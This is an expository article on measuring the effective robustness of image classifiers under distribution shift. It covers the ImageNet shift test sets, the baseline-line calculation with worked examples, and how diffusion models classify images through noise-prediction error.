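# Effective robustness of generative image classifiers

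## Image classifiers and the test sets used to measure distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, from goldfish to acoustic guitars. Researchers train a model on about 1.2 million of these photographs and test it on a separate validation set of 50,000. The share of the validation set that the model labels correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because those photographs come from the same process as the training ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share it labels correctly among pictures of the same classes that were gathered or altered in a different way. This difference between the two sets of pictures is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy.

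The drop in accuracy differs between models, even those with the same ID accuracy. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested several versions of ResNet, a family of convolutional networks whose 50-layer member, ResNet-50, is a common reference model. A plain ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, but only 36.1% of paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes. After training on heavily distorted copies of the photographs, the same network scored 92.0% and 46.8%, a gain of 10.7 points on the renditions that the ordinary test set does not show. A plain ResNet-152, which is deeper, scored 93.2% and 41.3%. Some or all of its gain on the renditions may come from being a better classifier of ordinary photographs.

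The ResNet-152 pattern is typical. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that, among models without robustness training, ID accuracy predicted accuracy well on most of the naturally shifted sets. Ranking models by raw OOD accuracy therefore largely repeats their ranking by ID accuracy. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5, so they would call the first more robust. They propose measuring effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on shifted data beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. Any comparison between kinds of classifier needs some such correction, since the kinds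 seldom have the same ID accuracy.

### Discriminative, generative and contrastive classifiers

A discriminative classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the image x. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training raises the probability of the correct label on labelled images. ResNets work this way, as does AlexNet, an older convolutional network often used as a baseline. Training favours any feature that separates the classes, even one unrelated to the object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone is strong evidence for the label. The background here is a spurious feature, meaning one that accompanies the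 label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

A generative classifier models p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label. This is a much larger task than modeling only the boundary between classes, because the model has to account for the whole image. Engineers mostly build such models to generate images, such as a picture of a goldfish from the label "goldfish". To classify an existing image, one computes its probability under each label and picks the label that makes the image most probable. The relevant models here are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece.

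Contrastive models learn to match images with text. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and another for captions. Training pulls the numerical representation of an image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other images' captions. To classify an image, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot use because the model needs no training on the task's labelled images. CLIP gives no probability for the image itself, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, class it as discriminative. They also warn that it is unclear whether the test images in a "zero-shot" evaluation resemble images in the model's training data. For CLIP, therefore,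 ID accuracy means accuracy on ImageNet as a reference dataset, and "out-of-distribution" means different from ImageNet, but not necessarily from CLIP's training data.

### From the probability of an image to a label

A classifier has to choose a label, and a generative model supplies only p(x | y). Bayes' theorem connects the two. The probability of an image and a label occurring together factors in two ways:

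p(x | y) p(y) = p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

Dividing by p(x), and writing p(x) as a sum over all K classes, gives

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / [p(x | 1) p(1) + … + p(x | K) p(K)]

The denominator is the same for every candidate label, so it cannot affect which label comes out on top. Taking logarithms, the decision rule is to choose the y that maximises

log p(x | y) + log p(y)

The term p(y) is the label prior, the probability of each class before seeing the image. Li and colleagues take it to be uniform, p(y) = 1/K. The prior then adds the same constant, −log K, to every class's log score and doesn't affect the choice of label, so the classifier chooses the label under which the image is most likely.

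A uniform class prior suits ImageNet, whose validation set has 50 images of each class, but it would cause errors on data with unbalanced classes. Suppose that 90% of the animals at a site belong to a common species and 10% to a rare one, and that a photograph is three times as likely under the rare label. With a uniform prior, the classifier predicts "rare". With the true prior, the probability of the rare species is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25%, so "common" is the better prediction. A discriminative model trained on photographs from that site also learns the 90:10 ratio.

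Generative and discriminative classifiers also rely on different distributions staying fixed under a shift. Wang and colleagues distinguish label shift, in which the class frequencies change but p(x | y) does not, from covariate shift, in which the images change but p(y | x) does not. A perfect generative model needs only a new class prior to handle pure label shift, while a perfect discriminative model needs no change under pure covariate shift. Real test sets seldom fit either description cleanly, and real models only approximate these distributions.

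### The ImageNet test sets

**ImageNetV2** is an attempt to replicate the ImageNet validation set with new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected photographs from Flickr, which the original had also drawn on, and kept to uploads from a similar period. They showed grids of 48 candidates to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who ticked the images that contained the target class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The main version has 10,000 images, ten per class, sampled to match the selection frequencies of the original validation images.

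Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Their ranking hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The size of the drop depends on how the images were sampled. When Recht and colleagues took the ten most frequently selected images of each class from the same pool, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original instead of 11.8 below it. Engstrom and colleagues later found statistical biases in the set's construction and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, put the corrected drop at 3.6%. Papers also differ on whether ImageNetV2 is a distribution shift. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it among the in-distribution tests, while Taori and colleagues treat it as a natural shift.

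**ImageNet-Sketch** is much further from the original. Wang and colleagues wanted images that kept shape but removed colour and texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the search to black and white, took 100 results per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. The set has 50 images per class, 50,000 in all. Some classes had fewer than 50 usable drawings, so they added flipped or rotated copies, which means the set contains fewer than 50,000 independent drawings. AlexNet classified 12% of the images correctly.

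**ImageNet-R**, for "renditions", is the set of paintings, toys and cartoons on which the ResNets above did badly. The original ImageNet instructions told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks and colleagues collected the excluded kinds of image by searching Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon" and words like "origami", "tattoo" and "embroidery". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students checked them again. The set has 30,000 images in 200 classes. It also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, minus mirrored duplicates and some faulty images, so good scores on both sets are not fully independent evidence.

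Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed **ObjectNet** so that the background would not reveal the object. Mechanical Turk workers used a mobile app to take new pictures of objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and its licence forbids fine-tuning on the images. The paper, *ObjectNet*, reports a 40–45% drop in performance. Odd angles don't account for all of the drop, because ObjectNet scenes also tend to be busier, whereas ImageNet pictures often show one object by itself, as the reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that running the models on the isolated object instead of the whole scene improves performance by 20–30%.

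**ImageNet-A** needs the most care because classifiers were used to select its images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 classes from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of every photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then capped each type of confusion at 15 images and picked clear, single-class pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet filter left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs, the cap left 1,452, and the hand selection left 80. The whole set has 7,500 images.

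The ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A score about zero on it by construction. A new ResNet-50 trained by Hendrycks and colleagues scored 2.17%, compared with roughly 90% for humans. A low ResNet-50 score on ImageNet-A is therefore not evidence that ResNet-50 is unusually fragile, and another kind of model may score higher partly because it misclassifies different images. But the images are also hard for other architectures. A small vision transformer, which doesn't use convolutions, scored 19.0%. The filtering also changes the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

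**ImageNet-C** consists of ImageNet validation images altered by 15 algorithmic corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it with a summary score that divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averages over the 15, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7. The paper also reports a version that first subtracts each model's error on clean images, and by that measure the ResNets barely improve on AlexNet. Other papers report mean accuracy instead, sometimes over 19 corruptions, so their figures can't be compared directly with the summary score.

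Several of these sets cover only some of the 1,000 classes, and ID accuracy depends on which classes are included. ResNet-50 gets about 76% on the full validation set but 92% on validation images from the 200 ImageNet-R classes, few of which are easy to mistake for one another. Taori and colleagues therefore measure ID accuracy only on the classes that each shifted test set covers.

### Kinds of shift

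The first five test sets are what Taori and colleagues call natural shifts, meaning that their images are unaltered, with minor exceptions such as the flipped sketches. ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift because it consists of existing test images altered to test robustness. Synthetic shifts are easy to make and precise, but they are a poor substitute for natural ones. Across the non-standard models that Taori and colleagues studied, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Hendrycks and colleagues were more hopeful, since training on distorted images had helped on ImageNet-R. The two findings are compatible because renditions and distortions both disturb texture, while ImageNetV2 does not. None of the augmentation methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried helped much on shopfront photographs from a new country, where texture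 was hardly the issue.

In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same subgroups in different proportions. If 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand in a pasture, a model that has learned to recognise the pasture can be right on 95% of cows while missing every cow on a beach. It will then do badly on a test set with more cows on beaches. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA have versions with the subgroup labels needed to calculate it, but the ImageNet sets above have no such labels.

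Adversarial attacks are a different question. An attacker takes one image and one classifier and searches for a small change δ to the pixels that makes this classifier fail; Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes the search as maximising the classifier's loss over all changes up to a fixed size. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast with corruptions in two formulas:

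- corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)
- adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

Robustness to distribution shift is an average over image changes that don't depend on the classifier f, whereas adversarial robustness is a worst case tailored to f, so every model faces its own test images. ImageNet-A is closer to the first, despite the word "adversarial" in its paper's title, because its photographs are unaltered and the same for every model. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, although one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above expectation on ImageNet-R. A generative classifier's robustness to attacks therefore has to be measured separately.

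## How effective robustness is calculated

Calculating effective robustness requires an estimate of the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model would have at a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues based this estimate on existing models. Their testbed has 204 models, 78 of which they call standard. The standard models range from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet and have no training data beyond ImageNet and no feature intended to improve robustness. Another 86 have a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training (training on images altered by an attack) or special data augmentation, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The stated counts add up to 194, not 204.

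Most of the 213 test conditions are image corruptions at different severities. The seven natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests built from two collections of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each collection, one test scores the model on a single "anchor" frame per clip, and the other scores its worst prediction among the frames around the anchor. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

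### The baseline line

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of every standard model.
2. Convert each accuracy a to the logit scale, logit(a) = log(a / (1 − a)).
3. Fit a straight line to the converted values, logit(acc_OOD) = c + m · logit(acc_ID).
4. Convert the line back to ordinary accuracies. The result is the baseline function β(x), the OOD accuracy to expect from a standard model with ID accuracy x.

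The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The fit excludes models with interventions or extra data. It uses a logit scale because a straight line can go below 0% or above 100%, while accuracy cannot. The scale also stretches the ends of the range, so going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step nearly four times as large as going from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the straightest lines. The share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains, r², was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 0.83 on those of YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

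Here is an example with invented numbers. One baseline model scores 70% ID and 50% OOD, and another scores 80% ID and 62% OOD. On the logit scale these are the points (0.847, 0) and (1.386, 0.490), so the line through them has slope m = 0.490 / 0.539 = 0.908 and intercept c = −0.770. A new model scores 75% ID and 60% OOD. The logit of its ID accuracy is 1.099, so the line predicts an OOD logit of −0.770 + 0.908 × 1.099 = 0.228, which is an OOD accuracy of 55.7%. The new model's effective robustness is 60 − 55.7 = +4.3 points.

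### Relative robustness

An intervention can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model worse on both test sets, provided that ID accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the intervention causes. If f′ is the model f after the intervention,

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

Substituting the definition of ρ into this formula shows how the two measures are related:

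τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc_ID(f′)) − β(acc_ID(f))]

The first bracket is the gain in effective robustness, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same change in ID accuracy. If the new model in the example was made by modifying the 70% baseline model, its OOD accuracy rose by 10 points, 4.3 from effective robustness and 5.7 from higher ID accuracy. If it was made by modifying the 80% model, its OOD accuracy fell by 2 points, because lower ID accuracy reduced it by 6.3 points and effective robustness raised it by only 4.3. Only the first modification is worth making, even though the new model's effective robustness is the same in both cases.

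Adversarial training often resembles the second case. On the worst-frame video tests, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so on average they classified those frames less accurately than the ordinary ResNet-50. Relative robustness alone has the opposite weakness, since any improvement in ID accuracy tends to raise it. An EfficientNet-B7 with 84.7% ID accuracy is far more accurate on ImageNetV2 than a ResNet-50 with 76.1%, yet its effective robustness there is only 0.1 points. Taori and colleagues ask for both values to be positive.

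### What the measure showed about robustness interventions

Few interventions passed that test on natural shifts. One ResNet-50 was trained with both DeepAugment, which uses heavily distorted copies of images, and AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image. Its effective robustness was 14.2 points on corruptions and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but −0.1 on ImageNetV2. Another network, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point when the test images had altered saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

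Training on more data helped more often, but not reliably or by much. On ImageNetV2, the highest effective robustness in the testbed was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. Models trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection with 300 times as many images as ImageNet, scored −0.2. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points, but some of the extra training data may have contained paintings and cartoons, and Taori and colleagues could not find out how many.

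They also trained models on smaller random parts of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not, so training on less of the same kind of data moves a model along the line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use this result to rule out the size of CLIP's training set as the reason for its robustness. CLIP appeared after the testbed, and its accuracy drops by 6 points on ImageNetV2, about half the usual drop, so the earlier finding that large gains on such shifts were out of reach is out of date.

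### The kink on ImageNet-A

A single straight line does not fit ImageNet-A, because accuracy on it stays flat as ID accuracy rises to ResNet-50's level and then climbs steeply, with a slope of at least eight. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 mostly fail on the same photographs it does, so the filtering leaves them all near chance, however much their ID accuracy differs.

A single straight line through such a bend would be too high near ResNet-50 and too low at both ends. The strongest ordinary networks would then appear to have effective robustness only because their accuracy is far from ResNet-50's, and networks with accuracy close to it would seem fragile. Taori and colleagues instead fit one line to the models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it. With this baseline, interventions on ResNet-50 made little difference on ImageNet-A.

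The steep part of the line also magnifies errors in ID accuracy. The matching ID test set has 10,000 images, 50 for each of 200 classes. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.6 points, which a slope of eight turns into nearly 5 points of predicted ImageNet-A accuracy. Any ImageNet-A score on the steep part, including the diffusion classifier's, must therefore be well above the line to count as effective robustness. Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots because of the kink.

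### Where the line holds

The evidence so far comes from ImageNet models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same relation in other data with more than 3,000 trained models, many of which used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their plots use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This scale stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does.

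| Training data | OOD test set | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
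| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | Cameras at new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras at new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on 1% to 80% of the training images moved it along the line. For shifts like these, a model above the line therefore has robustness that ordinary changes in training don't produce.

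Miller and colleagues also give a simple case in which such a line must appear. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a displacement of size κ in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

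Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (κ / (γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the weights align with the direction of the shift. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and every classifier lands close to the line. On the probit scale, the second term is the classifier's effective robustness. It can be large if the training data contained information about Δ, and Miller and colleagues use this to explain why pretraining on other data can put a model above the line.

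The same reasoning suggests that the linear relation should fail when the data vary more in some directions than in others but the shift adds noise equally in all directions. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise, but rose to 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

### Weak, curved and negative relations

In *Accuracy on the Line*, the linear trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose OOD images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A baseline fitted to these results means little, because ordinary models with the same ID accuracy can differ by 45 points in OOD accuracy.

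Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy within the scattered Camelyon17 results. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten rounds of training. For almost every network, more rounds brought slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. To cover a wider range of accuracies, they also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with an added penalty that pushed the classifiers in each set to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

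Whether this trend was visible depended on which models were included. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten rounds of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together, the trend vanished and left a vertical streak, as in an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues. Four of five other datasets showed negative relations to some extent, including Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature. Teney and colleagues also cite work by Liang and colleagues on subpopulation shifts, where the relation bends and is negative among some models but positive among others.

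Spurious features explain how ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls. If a background goes with one class in the training data and another in the shifted data, relying on it more raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues prove that adding one spurious feature to a linear model lowers the ID error and, if the feature's relation to the label changes enough, raises the OOD error. They suggest that ID and OOD accuracy rise together along a line under small shifts such as ImageNetV2 and that larger shifts break this pattern, but they call this ordering informal.

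Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that memorising wrong labels can also contribute to a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a spurious clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the spurious clue. It was also positive, though weaker, when the networks saw the wrong labels but did not fit them all, for instance because training stopped early.

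Sanyal and colleagues' theoretical model shows why memorising wrong labels can lower OOD accuracy. To fit a wrong label, a linear classifier has to give weight to features unrelated to the class. Each of these features has little effect on ID data. If a shift moves many of them against the classifier's decision, their effects add up, and under the model's conditions the probability of an error approaches 1 as the classifier uses more irrelevant features. Adding data does not solve the problem if the rate of wrong labels stays the same, because the classifier then has more of them to memorise. In their simulations, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

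*ODP-Bench* (2025) also finds problems with spurious correlations. It tests algorithms that predict a model's OOD accuracy, and these fail on subpopulation shifts where such correlations are strong. On PACS, a set of images in several styles, the benchmark uses a split by category without such correlations. Five algorithms tested on this split ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These algorithms do not use the baseline line, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

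This doesn't overturn the ImageNetV2 result, where 219 models lie almost exactly on a line, but it does mean that one has to plot the baseline models for each new shift before using β. If the line slopes downward, a model's effective robustness perversely rises when its ID accuracy improves and its OOD accuracy stays the same.

### How the value depends on the choices behind it

**Baseline models.** If the second baseline model in the invented example had scored 66% OOD instead of 62%, the prediction for the new model would be 57.7%, and its effective robustness would fall from 4.3 to 2.3 points. Real testbeds have many more models, so each one matters less, but a whole group of models can follow its own line. On iWildCam, pretrained networks follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without further training,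 which is possible because ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its replication. Whether a pretrained model has effective robustness can therefore depend on whether the baseline includes other pretrained models.

**The ID test set.** A new model's ID accuracy has to be measured on the same images as the baseline models' accuracy. If a model scores 75% on all ImageNet classes and 92% on an easier subset, putting 92% into the example's line raises the predicted OOD accuracy from 55.7% to 81%. Taori and colleagues repeated their plots with the full validation set instead of only the matching classes and reached the same conclusions, so either choice can work if it is the same for every model. The ID set can also affect how well the line fits. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found a less regular relation between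 ID and OOD accuracy with a different split between training and ID test images. Models with different training data are harder to compare because one test set may be in-distribution for some and not for others. Using several ID test sets can help in that case.

The scale of the axes hardly matters between the two baseline models of the example, where a straight line through the raw percentages predicts 56.0% for the new model and the logit and probit lines both predict 55.7%. Outside that range, the predictions differ more. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the raw line predicts 80% OOD accuracy, the probit line 86% and the logit line 87%. If this model scores 84% OOD, its effective robustness is +4 points by the raw line, −2 by the probit line and −3 by the logit line. For a model with 25% ID accuracy, the raw line predicts −4%, which is impossible. Extrapolation is risky on any scale,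 especially for a new kind of classifier that is much weaker or stronger than the models used to fit the line.

**Sampling error.** If the new model's 60% comes from 10,000 OOD images, the 95% margin is about 1 point. Its ID accuracy, measured on 50,000 images, adds a smaller error, and the combined margin is about 1.1 points if the two errors are independent. An effect of 4.3 points is well above that. On the 1,109 anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, however, the margin for OOD accuracy alone would be 2.9 points. Taori and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of the line by drawing 1,000 random samples of their standard models, with replacement, and refitting the line to each. This measures how much the line depends on which standard models happened to be in the testbed, but not how it would change with another kind of baseline model.

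Ordinary networks also scatter around the line. On ImageNetV2, a wide version of ResNet-101 has an effective robustness of −0.9 points, and GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, has +1.0. Two ResNet-50s in the testbed have ID accuracies of 76.13% and 76.14% but effective robustness of −0.8 and −0.4 points. A difference of half a point between two classifiers on this test set may therefore not reflect any difference in how they work.

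### Why a positive value does not mean high accuracy

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on a shifted dataset and the accuracy predicted from its performance on ImageNet, so an inaccurate model can still score well. One ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained on images with defocus blur, classifies only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points. EfficientNet-L2 classifies 88.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly and has an effective robustness of +1.1 points. The ResNet-50 exceeds its predicted accuracy by slightly more, but it would still be a poor choice for labeling new photographs.

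Effective robustness cannot be high when the predicted accuracy is already close to 100%. If the line predicts 97%, even a perfect classifier has an effective robustness of only 3 points. Effective robustness can also fall as a model becomes more accurate. Andreassen and colleagues, whose results Miller and colleagues summarise, found that this happened to pretrained models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task.

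## How a diffusion model is used as a classifier

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the random noise mixed into a labelled image, given the mixture and the label. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The same network can classify a photograph by predicting the noise added to it with each candidate label in turn. If the photograph shows a goldfish, the prediction should be slightly more accurate with the label "goldfish" than with "tench", so the classifier picks the label that gives the most accurate prediction.

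Li and colleagues (2023) built a classifier on this idea, and Clark and Jaini (2023) proposed a close variant at about the same time in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. Neither method trains the network any further. Both groups used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator, and wrote each label as a prompt such as "a photo of a goldfish". Clark and Jaini also used Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. Li and colleagues also used DiT-XL/2, which takes a class number instead of text and was trained only on ImageNet.

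### From noise prediction to a label

The noisy version of an image x is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a sample of Gaussian noise and t, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, sets the noise level. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_1 is nearly the clean image and x_1000 is nearly pure noise. The network's prediction of the noise under label y is ε_θ(x_t, y). Classification takes four steps:

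1. Draw a noise level t and a noise sample ε, and compute x_t.
2. Run the network on x_t once for each candidate label and record the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖².
3. Repeat with new values of t and ε, and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the smallest average.

Each evaluation is one pass through the network on one noisy version of the test image, and the procedure never generates an image. For Stable Diffusion and DiT, x is a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion turns 512 × 512 colour pixels into a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell. Imagen works directly on pixels, at 64 × 64 resolution.

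The method fails if the label hardly affects the prediction. The networks that enlarge Imagen's small pictures take the small picture as input along with the text. The small picture already shows what the object is, so the network can remove the noise well under any prompt. Clark and Jaini got only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet with the first of these networks.

### How the error stands in for the likelihood

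The decision rule for a generative classifier calls for log p(x | y), which a diffusion model can't compute exactly. The model defines the probability of an image through all the sequences of noisy images x_1, …, x_T that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up. Researchers therefore use the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which only needs sequences made by adding noise to x. If q is the noise-adding process, then

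log p(x | y) = log E_q[ p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x) ]
≥ E_q[ log ( p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) / q(x_1, …, x_T | x) ) ]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The second line is the ELBO. Every denoising step is Gaussian, so the mismatch between the model's step and the correct one comes down to a squared distance, and the bound becomes

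ELBO = −E_ε[ Σ w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² − log p(x | x_1, y) ] + C

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T = 1,000. Li and colleagues simplify this expression in three ways:

- They drop C, which is the same for every label and so can't change the ranking.
- They drop log p(x | x_1, y), which covers the last step from the least noisy image to the clean one. It is usually small next to the other 999 terms.
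- They set every weight w_t to 1.

Up to a constant factor, the result is the negative of the average squared error from the four steps above. Setting the weights to 1 is by far the largest change, and it means the score is no longer a bound on the model's likelihood. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), which applies the same algorithm to diffusion models trained from scratch, therefore presents the score as an approximation to log p(x | y).

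Even the exact ELBO can rank labels differently from the likelihood, because the gap between the two depends on the label. Suppose log p(x | y) is −100 for "goldfish" and −102 for "tench". If the ELBO is 5 lower than this for "goldfish" and 2 lower for "tench", its values are −105 and −104, so the classifier picks "tench" even though "goldfish" has the higher likelihood.

### Why every label needs the same noise

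The prediction error depends much more on the noise sample than on the label. Here is an invented example with four noise samples and an image of a goldfish:

| Noise sample | Error under "goldfish" | Error under "tench" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.418 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.599 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.006 |

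Under one label, the error ranges from about 0.13 to 0.60 across noise samples, while the two labels' errors on the same sample differ by only 0.005 to 0.007. With the same noise for both labels, "goldfish" has the lower error every time. But if "goldfish" gets samples 1 and 4 and "tench" gets samples 2 and 3, their average errors are 0.503 and 0.204, and the classifier picks "tench".

The variance of the difference between two errors a and b shows why sharing the noise helps:

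Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

With separate noise for each label, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Sharing the noise makes the errors rise and fall together, and the covariance then cancels almost all of that variance. In the example, separate noise would need nearly 9,000 samples per label to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.003, half the gap, while four shared samples reduce it to 0.0004.

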